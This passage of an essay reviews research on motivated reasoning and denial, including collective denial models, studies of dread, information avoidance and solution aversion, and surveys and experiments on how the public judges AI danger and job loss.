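If the others ignore the news and she faces it, she expects −18, because they will carry on and nine-tenths of her payoff depends on them. If she ignores it too, she will later remember no bad news, but in a group that habitually ignores bad news, that isn't evidence that there was none. She would therefore fall back on the original 90% chance and expect 7 on average. In this case, denial improves her expectations by 25 points and her present feelings by 5, which is twice what she loses by it. The same people with the same news could therefore end up all facing it or all denying it.

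Bénabou shows that both results are possible, for some strength of anticipatory feeling, when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the original chance that the project would go well, and θ_H and θ_L are its values after good and bad news. In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 18. The condition is easiest to meet when disaster seemed unlikely at the start and when each member's fate depends mostly on what the others do.

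A member whose decisions affect the others much more than theirs affect her, such as the head of a firm, tends to spread her realism or denial to them. If someone reminds the group of bad news, the others may not want to listen, particularly if they have already done the work and would only lose hope by listening. Bénabou therefore thinks that groups should protect dissenters before there is any bad news to suppress.

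He expects collective denial to be most common in ventures that use new and complex technology, usually make money, carry a small chance of disaster and are hard for their members to leave. A firm racing to build advanced AI could fit this description if its staff have seen evidence that going ahead would do more harm than good, even to themselves, and if each of them has little influence over the result compared with colleagues and rival firms. They must also have strong feelings about the future, and quitting must offer them little protection, for example because a catastrophe would also reach former employees. An engineer in this position gains most from denial when everyone else is pressing ahead. The model also implies that she would find it easier to believe a bad test result if rival firms credibly promised to stop after one.

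The first assumption is the most doubtful, because AI researchers disagree about what the evidence means, whereas everyone in Bénabou's model understands the news the same way. His model also assumes that a member who faces the bad news will stop work. An engineer might fully accept that AI is dangerous but keep building it because she thinks her firm is more careful than the one that would overtake it, so a race can continue without anyone being in denial.

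Bénabou's direct evidence about groups was also limited. He drew on case studies and official inquiries into disasters, including the loss of two space shuttles and the collapse of the energy company Enron. He said nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

### Can people choose what to believe?

None of these models requires people to believe something just by deciding to, which nobody can do. Caplan says people can go along with whatever feels best, without first working out the truth and rejecting it, and start checking only when a mistake looks likely to harm them. In Bénabou's model, people influence their beliefs through what they pay attention to and remember, and those who know that they tend to forget bad news trust their own optimism less. To underweight AI danger, a person might only have to avoid thinking about it. She would need some sense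 that being wrong would make little difference to what happens to her, but she can get that from knowing that she has almost no influence over a worldwide danger, without knowing how large the danger is.

The models predict that people's beliefs will lean towards whatever outcome would benefit them. Bénabou cites a 2011 experiment by Guy Mayraz in which participants would either buy or sell at a future price. They earned money for accurate predictions of that price, yet their predictions still depended on whether they would gain from a high or low price. In another experiment he cites, participants predicted which of two events would occur, and they reversed their predictions depending on what they stood to gain, even though accuracy paid. Honest disagreement about the evidence does not easily explain either result.

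The models also predict that the bias will shrink as mistakes do more harm to the person making them, but the evidence for this is less clear. Brunnermeier and Parker point to weather forecasters and professional odds-makers, who give very accurate probabilities. Paying participants for accuracy weakened the bias in Zimmermann's experiments but did not remove it in those of Mobius and colleagues. Perhaps the participants valued the comfort more than the money they lost, or perhaps the bias is partly a habit that doesn't change with the stakes.

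A bigger problem for these models is that so many people with no influence over AI worry about it. If being wrong has almost no effect on what happens to them and the danger is unpleasant to believe in, we would expect most of them to dismiss it, but polls show that they don't. Some may find the evidence too strong to ignore, and others may care enough about other people to want to face the danger.

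Errors that do the individual little harm can also be pessimistic. Caplan, for example, argues that the public underestimates how well the economy has done and will do. People may enjoy feeling that they have seen through official optimism, or may want to agree with friends who are alarmed. Bénabou notes that people who hate disappointment more than they enjoy hope would have a reason to ignore good news, though he thinks this is less common. An earlier version of *Groupthink* (2009) also extends his model to groups that become fatalistic. With this many possible motives, the theory could explain almost any level of worry after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to establish what each person would like to be true before asking what she believes.

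The models fit the public's attention better than its beliefs, since even among the voters in Jain's poll who said extinction was likely, few treated AI as a top issue. A voter who believes in the danger but rarely thinks about it can get most of the comfort of denial. But someone who can do almost nothing about a danger also has a good practical reason to think about other things, so her inattention alone is weak evidence that she is avoiding something painful.

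## Dread of the danger and dislike of the remedy

Someone who doesn't want AI to be dangerous may dread the catastrophe or object to what people would do to prevent it. The two motives are easy to confuse because both lead a person to dismiss the danger, but people with different motives should react differently to an effective remedy. Suppose a woman learns that a worldwide halt to AI development would almost certainly prevent a catastrophe. If dread has been keeping her from facing the danger, the news should make it easier to face by giving her some hope. If she owns shares in AI companies and hates the idea of a halt, the news gives her another reason to insist that there is no danger.

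### Waiting for a shock

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether dread changes what people believe by making them wait for possible electric shocks. Sixty participants in an Amsterdam laboratory watched striped patterns flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds each and said whether each one tilted left or right. They knew in advance that one tilt was dangerous and which one it was. After a dangerous pattern, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, at a strength the participant had earlier rated as at least 7 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could earn money for accuracy, so they had a practical reason to report what they saw. The experimenters also switched the dangerous tilt between left and right so that a general bias towards seeing one tilt would not affect the result.

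Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. In three online experiments with 1,054 more people, the threat was losing money instead of getting a shock, and the gap ranged from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Across all four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. This is a modest bias. If the two kinds are equally common, people with those scores will report a safe pattern about 54% of the time instead of 50%.

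The bias was larger when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. Evidence about AI danger is much more open to interpretation than a tilted pattern, so this finding suggests that dread could substantially bias how people judge it.

Engelmann and colleagues had based their predictions on a model like Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which people trade comfort against the cost of error. In their version, the size of the bias is

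W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

where σ is how strongly a person feels anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a dangerous pattern, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy. The last term, λ, is how hard it is for her to talk herself out of what she saw, which is harder when the evidence is clear. The formula correctly predicts more bias when patterns are ambiguous. It also predicts more bias when the threat is worse and less when accuracy pays better, and here it did less well. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Raising the prize for accuracy, in one case from 5p to £10, did not reduce the bias in any of the first three experiments.

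The fourth experiment suggests why. Participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, so they could count. This time a larger prize reduced the bias among people who responded by working harder and becoming more accurate. Wanting to be right apparently makes a person less biased when effort can get her clearer evidence. Someone thinking about whether AI will escape human control can't get clearer evidence by counting, so a strong wish to be right may not protect her from bias.

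In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the money at stake as either a possible loss or a possible gain. They found wishful thinking about losses but slight pessimism about gains. This may explain why earlier experiments, which mostly used gains, gave mixed results. Bénabou cited one of these, Guy Mayraz's price-prediction experiment, as evidence that people expect whatever would profit them. A later team that tried to replicate Mayraz's experiment found pessimism instead, so it supports the economists' models less than it seemed to.

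The effect of threats has held up better in repeated tests, though all of these tests come from one team. Engelmann and colleagues replicated their shock result with 50 new participants, and they found the same bias with two kinds of threat and three kinds of visual task. The bias also varied between people. Participants who were wishful in one half of the trials tended to be wishful in the other half, while some participants saw danger too often.

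An eight-second wait is very different from a danger that may be years off. The experiments do resemble AI danger as most people face it in one important way, because participants could do nothing to prevent the harm. But participants had to look at the screen, whereas Yoshua Bengio says he once looked away from the dangers of AI.

### Declining to find out

Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something relevant even though it is free or cheap to learn. Genetic testing for Huntington's disease is a good way to study it. The disease damages movement and thinking, usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, and kills people about 20 years later. It has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they did.

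Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data from a study that followed 1,001 people at risk for Huntington disease in the United States and Canada for about ten years. None had been tested for the disease when they enrolled. Fewer than 10% took the test during the study, although it cost little and the result could have helped them decide when to retire or whether to have children.

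At each visit, an investigator looked for signs of the disease, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Some untested people had signs so clear that the investigator was at least 99% sure they were ill. On average, these people put their chance at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it. This optimism also seemed to affect what people did. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to be retired as those who knew they didn't. People who were unsure were only as likely to be retired as those who knew they didn't carry it, even when their symptoms pointed to a chance of 90% or more.

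Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model. A person can go on believing that she is healthy only while she is untested, because she cannot unlearn the result. As her symptoms get worse, she loses more by planning for a healthy life, so the test becomes more worthwhile. This fits their finding that people with clearer signs were more likely to get tested. As many as half of those at risk may eventually take the test just to confirm what their symptoms have already made plain. If people treat AI danger the same way, they will look into it properly only once the signs are hard to miss.

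The 52% figure is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The investigators did not tell participants what they had concluded, and a woman who had not noticed her symptoms would be right to answer about 50%, given her family history. The disease impairs thinking, which may have stopped some people from noticing. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a later paper that calls the study's evidence compelling, takes its title from this problem. It is harder to explain in this way why some people said they had no chance of being ill. But their fears were not assigned at random, and as Engelmann and colleagues point out, without random assignment it isn't clear that a wish to avoid anxiety caused the optimism.

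The reluctance to test is better established, because Oster and colleagues cite similarly low testing rates in other data on Huntington's disease. They also cite much higher rates for some cancer genes, around 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history. Doctors can often treat those cancers if they catch them early. Perhaps people can bear bad news more easily when they can act on it, though a test is also more useful when there is a treatment.

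Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, propose that people who find a public issue too complicated to understand come to feel dependent on the government to deal with it. In their account, doubting a government they depend on would be uncomfortable, so people trust it more and avoid news that might shake that trust, which keeps them ignorant of the issue.

In early 2011, when the United States was still recovering from a recession, one of their five studies had 197 Americans read either a plain or a technical account of how the economy works. Participants then rated how much they would like to read various articles about the economy. Among people who felt most affected by the recession, those who had read the technical account were less interested in articles with gloomy or vague titles, but no less interested in cheerful ones. Boredom would not explain this, since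 bored readers should have lost interest in all of them. But among people who felt less affected, the technical account made gloomy articles more appealing.

In another study, Shepherd and Kay told some of their 163 American participants that the United States had 40 years of oil left and the rest that it had 240. Participants who thought energy management was complicated were more inclined to avoid learning about a shortage, but only if they believed the shortage was close. If this result is typical, urgent warnings about a complicated danger could make some of their intended audience avoid learning about it.

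These results are too weak to rely on. Three of the five studies had fewer than 60 participants, and several key findings only just reached statistical significance. Only the last study, of 58 Canadians, tested the whole chain from feeling helpless to avoiding the news, and the only thing it varied was whether people read the plain or the technical account. The researchers inferred the order of the later steps from a statistical model, so some participants may instead have trusted the government because they didn't want to think about the economy. The five studies support one another to some extent, but they all come from the same two researchers.

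### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) introduced the idea in *Solution Aversion* to explain why American Republicans are more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. They suggested that Republicans might object to the taxes and regulation that people usually propose to deal with climate change, since fear of climate change itself did not seem to them a sufficient explanation. Troy Campbell told Duke Today, in *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

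In their climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a policy for dealing with the warming. The policy was either a form of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach based on new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free-market approach. The policy made no difference to whether Democrats accepted the claim.

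Campbell and Kay also tested whether the effect was limited to conservatives. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. When it was looser laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. This suggests that people of any political outlook might doubt a danger, including one from AI, if they disliked the remedy enough.

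The samples were small. The three experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, and the result about Republicans depends on only some of the people in one of them. If, for example, 30 Republicans read each version of the policy, the 33-point gap between 22% and 55% would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from 10 to 56 points. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

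Another possible explanation is that Republicans were judging the source of the forecast, which is reasonable. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a proposed carbon tax may guess that it comes from environmental campaigners, whom she doesn't trust. If the same forecast comes with praise for the free market, she may think its source has no such agenda. A comparison between two remedies also cannot show whether regulation made Republicans more sceptical or the free-market option made them less so.

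Surveys don't settle whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the danger. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed in climate change were more likely to support climate policies, and that the link was stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans may oppose the policies because they don't believe in climate change, but Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could equally run the other way.

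No direct replication of the climate experiment seems to exist. In *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training* (2025), Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay apply the idea to compulsory diversity training, but Kay helped originate the idea, so this is not an independent check. Research on similar ideas gives some reason for doubt. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Campbell, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed people's attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between the parties. None of the messages increased donations. Also in 2026, another team repeated a study that had tried to win over conservatives by presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. The replication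 failed, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a public record of replications.

Solution aversion may still be real, since people may dislike a remedy without caring much about the wording of a message. But these results suggest that the true effect is probably a good deal smaller than 33 points.

### Twenty dollars and a reason for denial

The best reason for caution about all of these findings is a much larger experiment that found no effect. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, recruited 4,000 American adults who broadly matched the population in age, sex, income, education and region. Zimmermann had already found that people forget bad feedback about their intelligence, so he was not hostile to the idea of motivated reasoning. The study was a registered report, which means the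 journal accepted the plan before the data existed and could not reject the paper because of its results.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann wanted to give some people a motive for denial while leaving everything else the same. They told about 800 participants that $20 would go to an organisation fighting climate change unless the participant chose to keep the money. They then unexpectedly asked how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. Anyone who had kept the money would feel better if the answer was "many". Another 800 or so answered the same question after dividing $20 between two climate organisations. They could not keep any of it, so they had nothing to excuse. Participants in both groups could earn up to $4 for an accurate answer.

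If people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour, those who could keep the money should have given higher numbers. They gave slightly lower ones, averaging 33.3 compared with 35.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 lower to 0.8 higher, so the data largely rule out even a small average effect in the expected direction.

Two further comparisons, of what people chose to learn and how they behaved, found no statistically significant difference. Of those who could keep the money, 49.7% chose to watch a video that played down climate change instead of one that followed the science, compared with 51.5% of those who couldn't keep it. The other comparison tested whether people were more likely to keep the money if they could expect an excuse. Of those who knew about the videos while deciding, 44% kept the $20, compared with 41% of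 those who learned about the videos only afterwards.

The design addresses several obvious objections. About 41% of those who had the chance to keep the money before answering the question about scientists did so, which means many people had done something they might want to excuse. The question was sensitive enough to detect real differences, since Republicans in the comparison group gave answers 13 points higher than Democrats did. Poorer participants, for whom $20 presumably mattered more, showed no clear sign of greater bias.

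It is harder to tell how the answers changed among those who kept the money. If they had risen by more than about two scientists while everyone else's stayed the same, we would probably see a higher average. But the 59% who gave up the money may have changed their answers too. Someone who has just given up $20 for the climate might want to think the sacrifice was worthwhile and so lower her answer, which would partly cancel out a rise among those who kept the money. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some support for this in an unplanned analysis. They also found hints that the temptation made Democrats more sceptical and Republicans less so, though neither effect was statistically significant.

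The stakes were also low. The computer picked one participant in ten for extra payment and, in the groups that answered the question about scientists, carried out only one of their two decisions. The chance of getting the $20 was therefore one in 20, which makes it worth a dollar on average. Participants who kept it had little to feel guilty about, and they had easier excuses than doubting the science, such as that $20 makes no difference to the climate or that everyone else would have kept it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that many people may think harming the climate is acceptable, in which case they need no excuse. They also suggest that denial may have more to do with political identity than with self-interest.

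They also asked their question within minutes, whereas the bias in Zimmermann's earlier experiment showed up only a month later. Someone who has flown often for 20 years has had much longer to find reasons not to worry about it.

The motive in this experiment was a wish to think well of oneself. Nobody had to wait for anything frightening, and the question did not mention any policy that participants might dislike. The result is therefore compatible with Engelmann and colleagues' findings about dread, and even with solution aversion. But it counts against the common assumption that people will deny a danger whenever they have a reason to, because the thousands of participants in this well-designed study had such a reason and showed no sign of using it. Anyone who says an engineer is unconcerned about AI because it suits her should be able to explain why her case is different. She may, for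 example, have far more at stake than $20 and far fewer easy excuses.

### If the remedy is a halt

Proposed remedies for AI danger range from rules requiring companies to test their models to an international agreement to stop building more powerful ones. Solution aversion predicts that the same evidence of danger will convince fewer people when it comes with a remedy they dislike. Testing rules should meet little resistance from the American public, since the Quinnipiac poll found wide support for independent safety standards. A halt would require much larger sacrifices, especially from people who build or invest in AI, so they would have a stronger motive to doubt the danger.

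However, a person can reasonably support testing and oppose a halt. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and either remedy would prevent half of it. If testing rules would themselves do 5 units of harm, they are worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If a halt would do 100 units, it is worthwhile only above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should therefore support the rules and oppose the halt. She would be biased if she said 10% when discussing testing and 2% when discussing a halt, because a remedy's drawbacks do not affect how likely the danger is.

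Nobody appears to have published a direct test of solution aversion about AI, though one would not be hard to run. Experimenters could give everyone the same report about a dangerous AI system, attach at random a proposal for testing rules, a proposal for a halt, or no proposal, and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. Comparisons with the group that saw no proposal would show whether a halt makes people more sceptical or testing rules make them less so. The report and the proposals should come from the same named source, so that readers can't infer from the remedy who is behind the warning. The samples would have to be much larger than Campbell and Kay's. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in belief from 50% to 40%, experimenters would need nearly 400 people in each group, and more if they wanted to compare, say, investors with everyone else.

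Such an experiment should look for bias in both directions. An illustrator who has lost work to AI might welcome a halt whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe, which could make her too ready to believe that it could. A campaigner for a halt might become more sceptical of the danger if she heard that the best protection against it is for responsible companies to build more powerful systems first. The gun-control result suggests that she would be no less prone to this bias than the investor.

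Experimenters should also ask people whether they think each remedy would work. An investor who dislikes the idea of a halt can accept that AI is dangerous and still say that China would never agree to stop, or that nobody could enforce the agreement. She may be right, but these beliefs are also convenient for her, and an experimenter who asked only about the danger would miss any bias in how she reached them.

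## Tests of how people receive unwelcome forecasts about AI

Several experiments have tested whether people doubt a forecast about AI because they dislike what it implies. The main ones come from *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral thesis in business that reports six online studies of Americans. Meikle paid each participant between 10 and 30 cents, and ran the studies years before ChatGPT, when few participants could have had much experience of AI.

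In one test, 802 people unknowingly made their own forecast. Meikle asked some to compare computers with humans and others to compare computers with chimpanzees. Participants said which was more intelligent and by how much, choosing between 100, 1,000 and a million times. They then estimated how fast computers were becoming more intelligent, choosing from options between 1% and 250% a year. Meikle calculated what the two answers implied for 50 years later and asked participants how far they agreed with the result. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers were improving by 50% a year was told that their answers implied computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

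On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.29 for the comparison with humans and 4.54 for the comparison with chimpanzees. Those averages include many people who had chosen growth too slow for computers to overtake either species. Among the 318 who chose growth of 50% a year or more, which always leads to overtaking, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. This implies almost no gap among the rest. Meikle concludes that people accepted the premises but rejected what followed from them because they want humans to stay on top.

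"Rejected" is too strong, since 4 is the middle of the scale and both groups leaned slightly towards agreeing. Overtaking humans is also harder than overtaking chimpanzees, so an unbiased person could well think it less likely. Meikle's design partly answers this objection, because each participant chose the starting gap for the species they were asked about, and the result followed from their own answers. But those answers were guesses from a short list of options, with nothing between 1% and 25%, and the calculation assumed that growth would continue at the same rate for 50 years. Participants who found it incredible that computers would be 600,000 times more intelligent than people could reasonably conclude that one of their guesses was wrong, whatever they wanted to be true.

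### The same forecast with a different ending

In another study, Meikle asked 639 people to rate their agreement with four predictions, one of which was that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks humans can do today. One group read the predictions alone, another read each with a pleasant consequence, such as people being free to pursue their passions, and a third read each with an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Before each rating, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if the statement were true. Across the four predictions, agreement averaged 4.16 with no consequence, 4.15 with a pleasant one and 3.66 with an unpleasant one.

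A prediction with a consequence attached can't be more likely than the prediction alone, and it is usually less likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of AI that can do most human tasks, and a 60% chance that such AI would cause mass unemployment. She should give the two together a 30% chance, even if she has no feelings about unemployment. The results from the group with pleasant consequences partly answer this objection, because adding a claim to those statements didn't reduce agreement. But she might think there is a 95% chance that such AI would free people to pursue their passions. The combined chance would then be about 48%, and a study like this couldn't detect so small a difference from 50%.

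One of the other predictions, that all cars on the road will drive themselves by 2040, is a better test. The added consequence was either that people will be able to sleep or watch films on the way, or that they will no longer be allowed to drive. Both consequences follow fairly directly from the prediction, so a gap between the two versions would be harder to explain without wishful thinking. Meikle averaged the four predictions together, so the result doesn't show whether there was one.

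Participants may also have used the scale to express disapproval. Someone who has just written a paragraph about how much she would hate mass unemployment might choose a low number even if she thinks it is likely, and she would lose nothing by doing so because participants weren't paid for accuracy. A better experiment would describe different consequences to different people and then ask everyone only about the prediction itself, as Campbell and Kay did with climate policies.

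Meikle's last study, with 909 people, tested whether disliking a forecast lowers belief in it more when progress is fast. Participants read that computers would either help people with their jobs or replace them, at a slow, moderate or fast rate. After writing about the good or bad consequences, they rated their agreement with a statement about where this would lead. The pleasant version described help with essentially all jobs, abundance and free time, and the unpleasant one described replacement, unemployment and poverty. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one, and fell from 3.99 for slow progress to 3.63 for fast progress.

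Meikle had predicted that the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant versions would be wider when growth was fast, but it was not significantly wider. He suggests that the sample may have been too small. With about 150 people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point, so it provides little evidence for or against this effect.

The two effects he did find are hard to interpret. Helping people with their jobs is much easier for a computer than replacing them, so readers had good reason to find the pleasant version more believable. The statement about slow growth gave the year 4516 and the one about fast growth gave 2055, and far more can happen in 2,500 years than in 40.

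### Sooner than the experts

In a separate sample of 388 people, Meikle found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. He had expected the opposite, which is also what we should see if people put off believing in AI they don't want. The public's median estimate was a 50% chance by 2040 of AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, compared with 2045 in an earlier survey of AI experts. For a 90% chance, the public said 2055 and the experts 2075. The public also expected computers to pass for human in an hour's typed conversation ten years sooner than the experts did. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, and Meikle acknowledges that they may have been the ones in error. But ordinary people were evidently quite willing to predict powerful AI when the question left out its consequences.

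These answers also make his other results harder to interpret. The typical person in this sample thought it 90% likely that AI would be able to do most professions by 2055. Yet a similar prediction for 2060 was one of the four that drew lukewarm agreement, even with no consequence attached. Since changing the question can make that much difference, it is unclear how much disbelief a half-point drop on an agreement scale represents.

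People in one survey underestimated what AI could already do. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, but a program had already beaten four professionals in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer in patients was 2030, but according to Meikle, computers had done that in 2016. The respondents may simply not have heard about these results.

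Meikle's own explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. He asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what $1 in a bank would become after 20 and 40 years. At 50% interest, the correct answers are about $3,300 and $11 million. The typical error implies that the median guesses were around $40 and $135. Even at 10% interest, 79% of participants underestimated the 40-year amount.

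Motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain these errors, and it would not readily explain why people underestimate their own savings. The mistake is also easy to make. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times, which he says comes to more than $184 billion. The correct figure is a million times larger, about $184 quadrillion.

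If AI improves exponentially, someone could therefore greatly underrate future AI without any motive for doing so. But AI may not improve exponentially. Although the computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades, doubling a machine's computing power need not double its intelligence. A person who expects AI to improve more slowly than computer chips may not be making an arithmetic mistake.

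Exponential growth bias can't easily explain why people agreed less with a forecast that computers would overtake humans than with one that they would overtake chimpanzees, because it should affect both forecasts. Wishful thinking may therefore play some part in Meikle's results. But people made very large errors about compound growth, while the differences in agreement that wishful thinking might explain were at most about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale.

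*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 paper by Meikle and Bonner, reports two further experiments on several hundred Americans. They found that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that people resist the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle told the University of Kansas that we may be "sticking our head in the sand" because we want to remain superior to AI. The second finding is open to the same objection as the chimpanzee study, since people who see an astonishing result have reason to doubt the guess that produced it. Meikle led both this work and the chimpanzee study, so independent researchers would also need to repeat the experiments.

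### Other people's jobs

People can easily picture losing a job to AI, and surveys regularly find that they expect it to happen mostly to others. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* has some of the best evidence, because the same people answered questions about their own jobs and about their industry. In December 2025, about 10% of American workers were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%.

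Other polls also find that more people expect AI to reduce jobs overall than worry about losing their own. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. According to TechSpot, 30% of employed people in that poll were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, while *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete.

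These polls don't necessarily show denial, because everyone in them could be right. If AI eliminates one job in ten in an industry, all its workers can correctly predict layoffs and nine in ten can correctly expect to keep their jobs. So far, most of them have been right to feel safe. Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* describes a survey of employed Americans in which only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, though the survey left out anyone who was still unemployed.

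The size of the gap also depends on what pollsters ask. Verasight asked about the next ten years in *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), but only about 2026 in *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), where 23% of adults, or about 32% of those who work, were concerned. A person can easily feel safe this year but unsafe over a decade. Kashmira Konduparty reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026 in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. Including the rest of the household makes the danger seem much more personal, partly because more people could lose a job.

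A survey could test for bias by asking workers how likely AI is to eliminate their own job, and what share of jobs like theirs it will eliminate over the same period. If a representative group of workers in one occupation thinks that 20% of its jobs will go, their estimates of their own risk should also average 20%. If they average 5%, the workers as a group are rating their own risk too low for their forecast, though any one of them might have good reason to feel safer than her colleagues.

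If the wish to keep a job makes people think it is safe, those who value their jobs most should feel safest. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports data that fit this prediction. He surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked how large a guaranteed income they would need to give up their jobs. Workers who needed a larger income tended to see less threat to their jobs from AI. But Jacobs points out that his model can't show which causes which. A worker who expects to lose her job anyway gives up less by leaving it, so her fear may be why she would accept a smaller income.

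People have felt less safe as AI has improved. The Boston Fed found that the share of workers worried about their own job rose from 5% to 10% in a year. Among people with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%. If these workers had been fooling themselves, evidence could still change their minds.

### Does using AI make people less worried?

People who use and like AI might also judge it less dangerous because they like it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who thought a technology was highly beneficial tended to think its risks were low, and that this was linked to how favourably they felt towards it overall. This pattern is suspicious because the dangerous technologies that people keep using are often very useful, since people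 would otherwise have little reason to accept the danger.

In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether feelings explain why people tended to judge highly beneficial technologies as low in risk. The link between the two judgments became stronger when people had to answer quickly, which left them less time to think beyond their feelings. The researchers also told people about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Learning about a technology's benefits could lower people's estimates of its risks, even though they had learned nothing about the risks.

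Unlike motivated reasoning, the affect heuristic doesn't require a person to want a particular conclusion. An engineer who enjoys working with AI could come to think it safe even if they would lose nothing by finding it dangerous. Someone who detests AI-generated pictures could likewise overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Research on attitudes to AI gives this idea mixed support. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described tasks involved in running a public discussion to 1,850 Germans and randomly attributed each task to a person or to AI. Participants were less willing to join the discussion when told that AI would do the task. This reluctance was weaker among those who saw more benefit in AI generally and stronger among those who saw more risk. General feelings about AI might have influenced their view of this use, but it is also sensible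 to judge an unfamiliar use by what one already believes about the technology.

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. Those who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of military AI. The researchers expected those who saw greater risks to be less supportive, as they would be if one general feeling about AI shaped all their opinions of it. Instead, after controlling for other attitudes, the researchers found that these people were slightly more likely to support military AI. Perhaps they thought their country needed the technology because it was dangerous.

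Surveys do not show that heavy users of AI are generally calmer about it. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four rounds of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026. In most rounds, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. Most people under 30 use chatbots, yet the Pew Research Center found that they were the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves.

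The Boston Fed found a more complicated pattern among workers who had some contact with AI. After adjusting for factors such as income, industry and age, it estimated that 21% of those who were neutral about whether AI had made them more productive feared for their jobs, compared with 6% of those who strongly agreed that it had and 6% of those who strongly disagreed. The affect heuristic might explain why the most satisfied users worried so little, but they may also be more valuable to their employers, and the workers who got nothing out of AI worried just as little.

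None of these comparisons shows how using AI affects a person's judgment. Worry can stop people from using it, and the Associated Press (2026) reports that many American workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about data privacy. If worried people stay away, the remaining users will look calm even if using AI has no calming effect. The opposite pattern in the Gallup data is just as hard to interpret. People who use AI every day often do work that AI can do, so they may have good reason to fear for their jobs. Fear might also lead people to use AI more, to try to keep up.

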